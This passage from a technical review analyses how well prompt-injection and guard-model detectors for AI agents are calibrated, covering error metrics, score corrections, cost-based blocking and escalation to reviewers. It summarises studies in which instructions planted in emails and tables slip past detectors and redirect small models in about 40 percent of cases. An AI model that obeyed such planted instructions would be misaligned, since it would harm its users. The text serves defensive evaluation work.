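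LLaDA-Guard, the classifier that *Safety Reconstructed* introduces, instead estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and how probable if it were safe, then takes the logarithm of the ratio. Applying the sigmoid function to this number gives a probability that the text is unsafe, assuming that half of all texts are unsafe.

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a number. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) has models state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. Asking may be the only option for commercial models that don't reveal token probabilities, such as gpt-5.4-mini. However, a ten-point scale is too coarse for rare attacks because it can't distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance.

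### Measuring calibration

When scores are finely graded, few items share the same score, so testers group neighbouring scores into bins. A reliability diagram plots the share of attacks in each bin against the bin's average score. For a calibrated defence, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean attacks are rarer than the scores imply. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many items each bin contains, so a point based on three items can look as important as one based on 300.

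Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into a single number, the average distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |a_b − s_b|,

where N is the number of items, and bin b contains n_b of them, with an average score s_b and a share a_b of attacks. Two other measures need no bins. Let p_i be the attack probability of item i, and let y_i be 1 if it is an attack and 0 if it is benign. Then

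Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

log loss = −(1/N) Σ [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)].

Lower is better for all three. These are their values for the defences discussed so far:

| Defence | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.88 | 0 | 0.068 | 0.252 |
| Always 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 for attacks, 0.5 for benign runs | 1 | 0.48 | 0.232 | 0.657 |

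ECE can't distinguish the useful defence in the first row from the useless one in the second. The Brier score and log loss can, because they also depend on separation, but this means a poor value could come from poor calibration or poor separation. The main difference between them is that log loss penalises confident errors more heavily. Scoring an attack 0.001 instead of 0.05 raises the Brier penalty only from 0.90 to 1.00, but the log-loss penalty from 3.0 to 6.9. An attack scored exactly 0 makes the log loss infinite, so software usually replaces 0 with a tiny positive number, which the report should state.

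The choice of bins can change ECE considerably. Suppose the defence had swapped its two highest scores, giving 0.7 to the 50 runs of which 45 are attacks and 0.9 to the 50 of which 35 are. With one bin for each score, ECE is 0.04. With a single bin from 0.5 to 1, the errors cancel and ECE is 0, because the average score in the bin is 0.8 and 80 percent of its runs are attacks. Very narrow bins can give even a perfectly calibrated defence a high ECE in a small test, because each bin holds few runs. If a bin contains ten independent runs that each have a 70 percent chance of being an attack, the observed share of attacks will differ from 70 percent by 11 percentage points on average.

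Testers can make bins equally wide or put equal numbers of items in each. Equally wide bins may leave most of the diagram empty. Liu, Huang and colleagues use 15 equally wide bins between 0 and 1, but they bin the confidence in the verdict. When there are two options, that confidence can't fall below 0.5, so only the top eight bins can contain anything.

Published ECE figures often compare verdict confidence with the share of correct verdicts, which can hide errors that cancel out. For example, a defence might score half its items 0.1 and half 0.9, when 20 percent of the first half and all of the second half are attacks. It then understates the probability of attack by ten percentage points in both halves. Its verdict confidence is always 0.9, because a 0.1 chance of attack is a 0.9 chance of benign. Its "benign" verdicts are correct 80 percent of the time and its "attack" verdicts 100 percent,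 which averages to 90 percent. ECE is therefore 0 for verdict confidence but 0.1 for attack probability.

### A log of flags shows only the top of the diagram

If the defence in the worked example records only what it flags, its log contains 50 runs at 0.9 and 50 at 0.7. An analyst who investigates all of them will find 45 attacks in the first group and 35 in the second, as the scores imply. If the defence had scored the other 400 runs 0.001 instead of 0.05, those scores would imply 0.4 attacks among them when there are 20, but the log would be identical.

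Calibration below the threshold therefore can't be checked unless the defence stores every score and someone labels a random sample of the unflagged runs. Labelling only the unflagged runs that later caused trouble isn't enough, because it leaves out the benign ones.

### Correcting for the attack rate

The scores in the worked example are calibrated for a test in which 20 percent of runs are attacks. They can't all stay calibrated when attacks become rarer, because calibrated scores have to average to the attack rate.

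The correction uses likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio of a score is the share of attacked runs that get it divided by the share of benign runs that get it. A score of 0.9 goes to 45 of the 100 attacked runs and 5 of the 400 benign ones, so its ratio is 0.45/0.0125 = 36. Putting it in place of R/F in the earlier formula for correct and false flags gives

odds of attack given the score = likelihood ratio × π/(1 − π).

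At an attack rate π of 1 percent, the odds are 36 × 1/99 = 0.36, which is a probability of 0.36/1.36 = 0.27. The same calculation for all three scores gives:

| Score in the test (20% attacks) | Likelihood ratio | At 5% attacks | At 1% attacks | At 0.1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 36 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 9.3 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |

At a 1 percent attack rate, a score of 0.9 therefore means a 27 percent chance of attack. The precision of 0.14 given earlier for that rate is an average over all flagged runs, whether they scored 0.9 or 0.7.

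An operator who has only the calibrated scores can correct them without likelihood ratios by converting each score to odds and multiplying by the new attack odds divided by the old ones, here (1/99)/(1/4) = 0.040. Scores calibrated on a balanced benchmark, where half the cases are attacks, need an even larger correction. A score of 0.9 on such a benchmark has a likelihood ratio of 9 and falls to 0.08 at a 1 percent attack rate. The same correction applies to LLaDA-Guard's output, which assumes that half of all texts are unsafe.

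The correction doesn't change the order of the runs, so AUROC stays the same. But the operator also has to convert the threshold, from 0.7 to 0.09. If it stays at 0.7, the defence will never flag anything.

Without the correction, the scores at a 1 percent attack rate would average 0.091, and ECE would rise from 0 to 0.081. More than half of this error comes from the runs scored 0.05, because there are so many of them. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) points out that benign runs, which are the majority, dominate a pooled calibration error in this way, which can hide how confident a detector is when it misses attacks.

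These probabilities assume that only the attack rate changes between the test and use, so that attacked and benign runs each get a given score as often as they did in the test. The earlier evidence on new tools and new text suggests that this assumption often fails. If 5 percent of benign runs in use scored 0.9, rather than the test's 1.25 percent, the likelihood ratio would be 9 instead of 36, and the probability of attack at a 1 percent attack rate would be 0.08 instead of 0.27. As with precision, calculating the probability for a range of attack rates is safer than relying on a single guess.

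### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

When scores are miscalibrated in the test itself, testers can fit a correction on labelled data that they don't use for evaluation. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number T, the temperature:

corrected probability = σ(z/T).

Testers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss. A T above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5, which helps if the defence is overconfident. With T = 2, for example, 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.05 becomes 0.19. Guo and colleagues tried several methods on image and text classifiers and found this method surprisingly effective. On one image classifier, it reduced ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 percent.

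Temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so a verdict that depends on which option is more probable stays the same. Flags based on any other threshold can change. In the worked example, T = 2 lowers a score of 0.7 to 0.60, so a defence that kept a threshold of 0.7 would lose the 50 flags at that score.

For the same reason, temperature scaling can't correct for a change in the attack rate. When attacks become rarer, every probability has to fall, and 0.9 has to cross 0.5 to reach 0.27. Dividing the log-odds by T moves scores above and below 0.5 in opposite directions, and never across it. If a tester fits T to 10,000 runs with a 1 percent attack rate, the best value is about 0.75. This improves the many scores of 0.05 by lowering them to 0.02, but it raises 0.9 to 0.95, although only 27 percent of the runs scored 0.9 are attacks.

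Platt scaling fits two numbers, a slope a and an intercept b:

corrected probability = σ(az + b).

Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes. A change in the attack rate multiplies the odds by a constant, which is the same as adding a constant to the logit, so adjusting the intercept b corrects for it. In the example, a = 1 and b = ln(4/99) = −3.21 change confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.05 to 0.27, 0.09 and 0.002. An operator with labelled data from actual use can fit both a and b, while one without it can calculate b from an assumed attack rate.

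*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) supports the argument with experiments on adapting image classifiers when the share of each class changes. Temperature scaling tended to do worse than variants with a separate intercept for each class, possibly because it left large systematic errors in the probabilities. Platt scaling also has limits. Guo and colleagues assume that the fitting and test data come from the same distribution, and an intercept fitted at one attack rate will be wrong at another.

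### Nine guard models on twelve benchmarks

The largest calibration studies in this area cover guard models, which classify prompts to a chatbot or its responses as safe or unsafe. Most of the unsafe texts in these studies are harmful requests or answers rather than injections, so their results do not apply directly to agent defences. *From Detection to Decision* and *Confidently Wrong*, both from 2026, study injection detectors.

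 *From Detection to Decision* does so as part of a system that passes uncertain cases to a reviewer.

Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine open guard models on twelve public benchmarks. Six of the models classify both prompts and responses, and three classify only responses. Average ECE on responses ranged from 11.4 percent for MD-Judge to 28.0 percent for a Llama-based classifier from the HarmBench project. The six models that handle both gave these averages, in percent (the middle column follows from the published figures):

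| Guard model | Prompts, all seven sets | Prompts, five mixed sets | Responses, four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.5 | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| Llama-Guard 2 | 22.9 | 20.7 | 23.2 |
| Llama-Guard 3 | 16.1 | 19.2 | 24.0 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 22.7 | 19.7 | 26.1 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 22.0 | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 18.1 | 18.8 |

WildGuard has the lowest average calibration error over all seven prompt sets, but two of those sets contain only unsafe prompts. Without them, Aegis-Guard Permissive has the lowest average, and the differences between models shrink. None of the six models is well calibrated with or without those two sets, but their ranking depends heavily on the share of unsafe prompts.

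Liu, Huang and colleagues conclude that guard models tend to be overconfident, though their appendix makes an exception for three of the nine models, MD-Judge and the two versions of Aegis-Guard. On one benchmark, most predictions by Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90 percent. Underconfidence must also contribute to some of the high ECE values. On SimpleSafetyTests, which has only unsafe prompts, Llama-Guard missed 13 percent of the prompts but had an ECE of 32.6 percent. Overconfidence can't contribute more to ECE than the error rate, because confidence can't exceed 100 percent. At least 19 of the 32.6 points therefore come from underconfidence. ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so a report also needs the reliability diagram.

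Jailbreaks made calibration on prompts much worse. The six models' expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 34.9 to 69.3 percent on jailbreak prompts and from 12.1 to 30.8 percent on the responses to them. WildGuard had the lowest ECE on the prompts, but it was still high at 34.9 percent, even though the model's F1 score was 92.8 percent.

Attempts to correct the confidence scores had mixed results. A temperature fitted on one benchmark, XSTest, and applied to the others barely helped on prompts, reducing Llama-Guard's average ECE from 28.5 to 26.3 percent and WildGuard's from 14.4 to 14.0 percent. On responses, it made MD-Judge's calibration worse, raising its average ECE from 11.4 to 14.5 percent. Fitting the temperature on just 100 examples from the same source as the test data worked better. On WildGuardMix prompts, this reduced Llama-Guard's ECE from 28.6 to 19.9 percent, while the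 XSTest temperature reduced it only to 26.0 percent.

Liu, Huang and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data. It divides the probability of each verdict by the probability the model gives that verdict when the input is blank. This is equivalent to adding an intercept that reflects the model's bias on blank input rather than the attack rate. The method slightly improved average ECE on prompts for five of the six models. The sixth, WildGuard, assigns a 99.5 percent probability of "safe" to a blank prompt, so the method multiplied its odds of "unsafe" by about 200, and its average ECE rose from 14.4 to 24.1 percent.

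### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Hu compared the two ways of getting a confidence from a language model. Safety-Flag combines seven safety benchmarks, with about 200 items from each, half of them harmful. Six general-purpose models chose between flagging and not flagging each item and stated a confidence from 1 to 10. Hu also recorded the token probability of the chosen option, then fitted a temperature to the token probabilities on half of the items and tested it on the other half:

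| Model | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence | Fitted temperature | ECE, token probability after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 0.088 | 5.9 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.105 | 6.2 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.086 | 8.1 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 0.166 | 5.7 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.040 | 2.7 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.189 | 9.0 | 0.118 |

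For all six models, stated confidence was better calibrated than raw token probability, but a low token probability was a better sign of a wrong verdict than low stated confidence. After temperature scaling, token probabilities were also better calibrated than stated confidence for every model except OLMo. A tester with labelled data and access to token probabilities should therefore probably use the scaled probabilities, and otherwise use stated confidence. The six are small open models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may give different results.

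The fitted temperatures show how extreme the raw probabilities were. Llama's temperature of 9.0 reduces a confidence of 99 percent to 62 percent. The improvement was measured under favourable conditions, because both halves of the data contain the same mix of benchmarks and about the same share of harmful items.

A low ECE did not mean that a model was a good moderator. OLMo had nearly the lowest ECE on token probabilities but missed 54 percent of harmful items. Llama flagged 85 percent of benign items, and its ECE was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. Its overall ECE of 0.368 depends on the even split between harmful and benign items. If only 5 percent of items were harmful, its ECE would be close to 0.7.

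Hu also tested four dedicated guard models, leaving out one benchmark that did not suit them. Their average ECEs ranged from 0.076 to 0.178, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. The comparison favours two of the guards, WildGuard and Aegis, because their training data overlapped with some of the benchmarks.

More recent work shows that guard models can be well calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* reports an average ECE of 0.0875 for LLaDA-Guard and 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, although Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that labels text and images without reasoning first. Its ECE was 0.043, and temperature scaling reduced it to 0.015.

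## Can the confidence decide what is let through?

An operator who wants a defence to act on its own has to turn its score into a decision, and the right cut-off depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let C_FP be the cost of blocking a benign run, C_FN the cost of letting an attacked run through, and p the attack probability. As in the earlier rule for removing a doubtful passage, blocking costs (1 − p)C_FP on average and letting the run through costs pC_FN, so blocking is at least as cheap when

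p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives this rule for any decision between two classes and points out that it can be rational to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

If a missed attack is 100 times as bad as a false block, the cut-off is 1/101, or about 0.01. All three scores in the worked example (0.9, 0.7 and 0.05) are above it, so the rule would block every run. That is the right decision in the test, where one run in five contains an attack. If each false block counts as 1 and each missed attack as 100, blocking all 500 runs gives a total of 400, from 400 false blocks. Blocking only the runs that score 0.7 or more gives 2,020, from 20 missed attacks and 20 false blocks.

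Where attacks are rarer, the operator has to correct the scores for the attack rate before applying the cut-off:

| Attack rate | Corrected scores | Runs that the rule blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (the test) | 0.9, 0.7, 0.05 | All |
| 5% | 0.65, 0.33, 0.011 | All |
| 1% | 0.27, 0.09, 0.002 | The top two levels |
| 0.1% | 0.03, 0.009, 0.0002 | The top level |

At a 1 percent attack rate, 10,000 runs contain 100 attacked ones, and the possible policies cost:

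| Policy | Attacks let through | Benign runs blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Block everything | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Block the top level | 55 | 124 | 5,624 |
| Block the top two levels | 20 | 495 | 2,495 |

An operator who applied the cut-off to the uncorrected scores would block everything. The resulting loss would be about four times that of the best policy and only slightly less than that of having no defence.

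The costs also vary by action. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the amount of the payment. If a false block costs $1, an agent should stop a $9 payment once the probability of an attack reaches 0.1, and a $9,999 payment once it reaches 0.0001.

The formula assigns no loss to a correct block, but blocking an attacked run usually leaves the user's task unfinished too. If every block has a loss of 1 and a missed attack has a loss of 100, the cut-off is 1/100 instead of 1/101, which makes no practical difference. If a missed attack has a loss of only 2, the cut-off is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

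The rule also needs calibrated scores. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that, if a score is calibrated, comparing it with this cut-off gives the best decision possible from the score alone. If the score is not calibrated, the cut-off needs tuning, as *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) notes. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes a simple way to tune it, which is to add up the costs at each possible threshold on labelled validation data and keep the threshold with the lowest total. The validation data must have the attack rate expected in use, or testers must weight it to match. Without weights, the lowest-cost threshold on the 500 runs of the worked example blocks everything.

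### Three detectors on unfamiliar data

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas measured how confident detectors are about the attacks they miss. He tested three released text classifiers, ProtectAI v2 and the 86-million and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Each threshold was set so that the detector flagged 1 percent of the benign texts in a collection of direct prompts, then kept fixed on all other data. The thresholds were very low, at 0.028 for ProtectAI v2, 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard and 0.021 for the smaller one.

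The indirect injections came from BIPIA, a benchmark from which Biswas took emails and tables and added one instruction at the end of each. Some instructions inserted scams or misinformation. Others changed the form of the model's answer, for instance by having it translated or encoded. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of attacks missed, and the second is the percentage of benign texts flagged:

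| Test data | Attacks | Benign texts | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts (used to set the thresholds) | 263 | 399 | 54.8 / 1.0 | 53.2 / 1.0 | 83.7 / 1.0 |
| Documents with scams or misinformation | 60 | 778 | 65.0 / 39.7 | 21.7 / 14.5 | 90.0 / 2.7 |
| Documents with answer-changing instructions | 150 | 778 | 69.3 / 39.7 | 69.3 / 14.5 | 96.7 / 2.7 |
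| Jailbreak prompts | 396 | 398 | 13.6 / 1.3 | 1.0 / 16.6 | 8.3 / 19.6 |
| NotInject | 0 | 339 | – / 46.0 | – / 19.2 | – / 13.0 |

Except for ProtectAI v2 on jailbreak prompts, the 1 percent false-positive rate held only on the data used to set it. On documents, ProtectAI v2 flagged 40 percent of the benign texts and still missed about two-thirds of the attacks.

An operator can use these figures to estimate how likely a passed text is to be an attack. The odds are the original odds times the miss rate, divided by the share of benign texts that pass. If 1 percent of texts are attacks, a prompt that the larger Prompt Guard passes has about a 0.01 percent chance of being a jailbreak. A document that it passes still has a 0.8 percent chance of containing an answer-changing instruction. With ProtectAI v2, that chance rises from 1 percent to 1.15 percent, because the detector passes a larger share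 of these attacks than of benign documents.

Resetting the thresholds did not help, because the scores of attacks and benign documents overlap too much for any threshold to separate them. When Biswas set the thresholds to flag 1 percent of the benign documents, the larger Prompt Guard missed 68 percent of the scams and misinformation and 96 percent of the answer-changing instructions. ProtectAI v2 missed at least 98 percent of each.

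Many of the missed injections worked. Biswas gave the documents to two small language models with no other defence and asked for a summary. The injected instruction succeeded in 41 percent of cases on one model and 43 percent on the other. For all three detectors, the uncertainty intervals for the success rates of missed and caught attacks overlapped, so there is no sign that the detectors missed mainly attacks that would have failed anyway.

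### Harmful wording or position in a document

To find out why the detectors missed so many injections, Biswas varied the wording of the instruction and its position separately. The instruction was worded either harmfully or innocuously, and it appeared either alone or inside a document. The average attack probabilities were:

| Detector | Innocuous, alone | Innocuous, in a document | Harmful, alone | Harmful, in a document |
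|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content rather than to the presence of a foreign instruction. This fits the larger Prompt Guard, whose score depends much more on wording than on position. It fits ProtectAI v2 poorly, because that detector scored innocuous instructions higher than harmful ones when they stood alone. Its score fell when the instruction was inside a document, and length does not explain the fall, since neutral padding of the same length raised the score. Biswas planned this experiment after seeing the main results and calls for replication.

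Prompt Guard gives innocuous instructions low scores partly by design. According to its model card, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the detector flags only texts that explicitly try to override earlier instructions. Meta dropped the previous version's separate "injection" label because it found that objective "too broad to be useful". An instruction to translate the answer can therefore count as a missed attack under Biswas's labels even though Meta would consider it correctly passed. Under either definition, the detector will not stop most such instructions in the documents an operator's agent reads.

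### Why rare misses vanish from the pooled error

On the documents with scams or misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard had an expected calibration error of 0.062 over all texts. Biswas calls this the pooled error and argues that it would pass a standard audit. On the attacks alone, the score was on average 0.907 below 1.

The 0.062 means little, because a detector that scored every text 0 would have a pooled error of 60/838 = 0.072 on this set of 60 attacks and 778 benign documents. On the answer-changing instructions, both Prompt Guards had a pooled error of 0.159, and a constant score of 0 would have given 150/928 = 0.162. A pooled error close to the share of attacks in the test is therefore a warning sign, even when it looks small.

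Biswas states the general problem as a proposition. Suppose a test contains N items, and the detector gives m attacks a score of at most e, where e is close to 0. These misses contribute at most m/N to the pooled error, however confident they are. If the tester adds benign items that the detector scores correctly, N grows and this contribution shrinks towards zero.

The proof uses the fact that the pooled error weights a bin of n items by n/N. Changing one of those items from benign to attack changes the bin's observed share of attacks by 1/n, which changes the pooled error by at most n/N × 1/n = 1/N. Changing m items therefore changes it by at most m/N. In 10,000 runs, 20 attacks scored almost 0 can add no more than 0.002 to the pooled error, although at a loss of 100 each they would account for most of the total loss in the worked example.

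The pooled error also gives equal weight to scores that are too low and scores that are too high. An attack scored 0.01 and a benign run scored 0.99 count as equally large errors, even if the first does the operator 100 times as much harm.

### What severity and the attack-conditional error measure

Biswas proposes two measures that leave out the benign items. Severity is the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, and the attack-conditional calibration error is the same average over all attacks. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it, while miss rates ranged from 1 to 97 percent. Biswas takes this as evidence that these detectors are almost certain whenever they miss.

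Most of that result follows from the thresholds. A missed attack by definition scores below the threshold t, so severity must be greater than 1 − t. With Biswas's thresholds, severity could not have been below 0.996 for the larger Prompt Guard, 0.979 for the smaller one or 0.972 for ProtectAI v2. *Confidently Wrong* acknowledges this floor and adds that missed attacks scored 0.001 to 0.007 on average, well below the thresholds in most cases. For the larger Prompt Guard, though, the average was about 0.002, half its threshold.

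Severity also depends on the scale of the scores. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the same Prompt Guard, with the threshold at 0.5. The detector missed the same 39,119 attacks before and after, but their average score rose from 0.011 to 0.287, so severity fell from 0.99 to 0.71.

The attack-conditional error has a more basic problem, which is that it does not measure calibration. The defence in the worked example is perfectly calibrated at the test's attack rate, yet its attack-conditional error over the 100 attacked runs is

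(45 × 0.1 + 35 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.95)/100 = 0.34.

At a threshold of 0.7, an attack scored 0.05 has a severity of 0.95. Biswas treats the ideal score for an attack as 1, which only a perfect detector can reach for every attack. Any defence that can't completely separate attacks from harmless runs will give some attacks low scores, and it is still calibrated at 0.05 if 5 percent of the runs with that score contain attacks.

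For the same reason, the measure changes when an operator corrects the scores for the attack rate. After correction to a 1 percent attack rate, the worked example is again perfectly calibrated, but it has an attack-conditional error of 0.85 and a severity of 0.998. Biswas's description of both measures as independent of the attack rate is true only while the scores stay fixed, and fixed scores can be calibrated at only one attack rate.

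Both numbers are still useful for describing the confidence a defence assigns to attacks. An operator can use them to see whether missed attacks lie just under the threshold, where a small adjustment might catch them, or far below it. Lan and colleagues' results are better evidence on this point than Biswas's own severities. With a threshold of 0.5, the missed attacks' confidence could have averaged anything up to 0.5, but the unscaled average was 0.011.

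The larger Prompt Guard's low scores understated the chance of an attack on the documents with answer-changing instructions. It scored 104 attacks and about 665 benign documents below 0.004, so attacks made up 13.5 percent of a group in which the scores implied less than 0.4 percent. If only 1 percent of all documents were attacks, attacks would make up 0.8 percent of that group, still at least twice what the scores imply. At an attack rate of 0.2 percent, the low scores would be about right, but they would be no better at separating attacks from benign documents. This poor separation is a stronger criticism of these detectors than poor calibration, because correcting the confidence cannot fix it.

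### Sending doubtful cases to a reviewer

A defence can pass some cases to a person or to a slower, better model. The classic version is Chow's rule of 1970, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates for two classes. If either mistake carries a loss of 1 and a review carries a loss of c, the system should decide when the probability of one class is below c or above 1 − c, and ask for a review otherwise.

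With unequal costs, the limits of this middle band change. Let a review cost r, and suppose for now that the reviewer is always right. Letting a run through is cheaper than a review when pC_FN < r, and blocking it is cheaper when (1 − p)C_FP < r. The system should therefore

- let the run through if p < r/C_FN,
- block it if p > 1 − r/C_FP,
- ask for a review otherwise.

With a loss of 1 for a false block, 100 for a missed attack and 0.5 for a review, runs with a corrected score below 0.005 pass, those above 0.5 are blocked, and those in between go to review. In the worked example at a 1 percent attack rate, runs scoring 0.27 and 0.09 go to review and those scoring 0.002 pass. The reviewer sees 575 of 10,000 runs, which adds 287.5 to the loss. The total loss is 2,287.5, compared with 2,495 for blocking the same runs. The difference is small because the 20 attacks scoring 0.002 pass either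 way, which adds 2,000 to both totals.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If the reviewer misses a share m of attacks and wrongly blocks a share f of benign runs, a review costs

r + p × m × C_FN + (1 − p) × f × C_FP.

When missed attacks do great harm, review is better than blocking only if the reviewer catches nearly all of them. For the runs at 0.27, the reviewer must miss fewer than 0.9 percent of attacks, even with no false blocks. For the runs at 0.09, the limit is 4.8 percent.

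*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to withhold a decision. An input can be ambiguous, because similar inputs belong to both classes, or it can be unlike anything in the training data. Systems that look for ambiguity often rely on the model's own confidence, and Hendrickx and colleagues point out that such systems are only as good as that confidence. Biswas applies this objection to injection detectors. A rule that sends uncertain cases to review will let through an attack scored 0.002, because the detector is confident that it is harmless.

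Looking for unfamiliar inputs avoids that problem but may send far too much to review. An early detector that Biswas trained on direct prompts flagged nearly every document, benign or not, because documents looked different from its training data. Biswas dropped it from the study. Until someone retrains it, a review rule based on unfamiliarity could similarly send all of a new application's traffic to the reviewer.

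### Allow, block or review on 47,611 examples

Lan and colleagues tested the whole arrangement. Besides the two Prompt Guards, they used Jev, a commercial model trained to give probabilities that software can act on, and GPT-5.5 as a judge that states an attack probability. They fixed prompts, temperatures and policies on separate data before the final test. Its 47,611 examples came from four collections, and 88.2 percent were attacks:

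| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Attacks missed at 0.5 | Benign texts flagged at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 judge | 0.897 | 8.4% | 17.1% | 13.0% |
| Jev | 0.871 | 12.5% | 64.9% | 4.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.757 | 1.2% | 93.2% | 10.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.714 | 0.9% | 90.8% | 14.3% |

Jev caught more attacks than the judge at a 1 percent false-positive rate, despite its lower AUROC. Prompt Guard's recall again depended heavily on which attacks were tested. At the same false-positive rate, its larger version caught 97.5 percent of attacks in Meta's private test of direct jailbreaks and 47 percent of the direct attacks in Biswas's test, but 1.2 percent in this test.

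BIPIA supplied 36,075 of the 41,981 attacks (86 percent), so the overall figures mostly describe performance on that benchmark. Biswas found that many of its attack categories are ordinary requests, such as recommending a book, and excluded them because a detector could reasonably score them low. Lan and colleagues mention no such exclusion. If their data includes these requests, whether passing them counts as a miss depends on how a miss is defined. Someone planted them to redirect the model, but most would do little harm, so a penalty of 100 for passing each one would be far too high.

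Lan and colleagues measured calibration before and after temperature scaling, except for Jev, whose probabilities they used unchanged. The last row is calculated for comparison:

| Detector | ECE, before → after | Brier score, before → after | Log loss, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 judge | 0.221 → 0.269 | 0.163 → 0.165 | 0.664 → 0.550 |
| Jev | 0.541 | 0.440 | 1.432 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.821 → 0.571 | 0.817 → 0.439 | 5.064 → 1.104 |
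| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.801 → 0.607 | 0.794 → 0.495 | 4.625 → 1.259 |
| Always 0.88 | 0 | 0.104 | 0.363 |

Jev was trained to make calibrated decisions, but had no consistent advantage over a scaled classifier. Its ECE was slightly lower than the larger Prompt Guard's after scaling, but its log loss was higher.

A constant score of 0.88 beats every detector on all three measures, even though it cannot distinguish attacks from benign cases. This is because attacks make up nearly nine-tenths of the test, and most of the detectors' errors come from giving attacks low scores. In a set with few attacks, the same detector scores would produce a much lower ECE. Lan and colleagues caution against applying the pooled figures to actual use.

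Pooling also hides how scaling affected each collection. For the larger Prompt Guard, scaling lowered ECE from 0.984 to 0.713 on BIPIA and from 0.319 to 0.118 on PIDS-Bench. It raised ECE from 0.179 to 0.342 on TensorTrust, which here contains only attacks, and from 0.070 to 0.295 on the benign prompts of NotInject. Scaling pulls every score towards 0.5, which worsens calibration wherever the scores were already confident and correct.

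For the decision policy, Lan and colleagues sent the cases about which a detector was least certain to the GPT-5.5 judge and let the detector decide the others. They then increased the share sent to review until the system missed at most 1 percent of attacks:

| Detector | Inputs sent to review | Attacks missed | Benign inputs blocked | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 91.89% | 0.998% | 40.55% | 1.387 |
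| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 92.45% | 0.998% | 43.69% | 1.394 |
| Jev | 92.55% | 0.943% | 45.84% | 1.349 |

All three needed review of more than 91.8 percent of inputs, in large part because so many of the inputs are attacks. A limit of 1 percent allows 419 missed attacks, but the larger Prompt Guard misses 39,119 at a threshold of 0.5. If it decides unreviewed cases at that threshold, at least 38,700 of those misses have to be reviewed, which is 81 percent of all inputs. The remaining reviews are needed because the least confident decisions are reviewed first, so the detector's confident misses come last.

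The share of inputs sent to review could be much smaller if attacks were rarer. When the larger Prompt Guard made the first decision, the published totals imply that at least 31 percent of benign inputs went to review, even if every attack did too. With the same cut-offs and a 1 percent attack rate, at least 32 percent of all inputs would therefore go to review. The share could be much higher, because the totals do not show how many attacks the system decided without review.

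The reviewer was also unusual, because Lan and colleagues had set its threshold to 0.0527 to miss as few attacks as possible. On the calibration data, it missed none but flagged 98.6 percent of benign inputs, so sending it a case is almost the same as blocking the case. By the formula above, with costs of 1, 100 and 0.5, using this reviewer always costs more than blocking at once, because clearing 1.4 percent of benign inputs saves less than the review costs.

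At a threshold of 0.5, GPT-5.5 flagged 13 percent of benign inputs in the final test but missed 17 percent of attacks. When nearly everything goes to review, the system's miss rate can't be much lower than the reviewer's, so the 1 percent limit on missed attacks led Lan and colleagues to a very low threshold. Their result applies to the detector and the reviewer together and does not mean that GPT-5.5 is a poor judge in general. A reviewer that better separated attacks from benign inputs could have met the limit with fewer false blocks.

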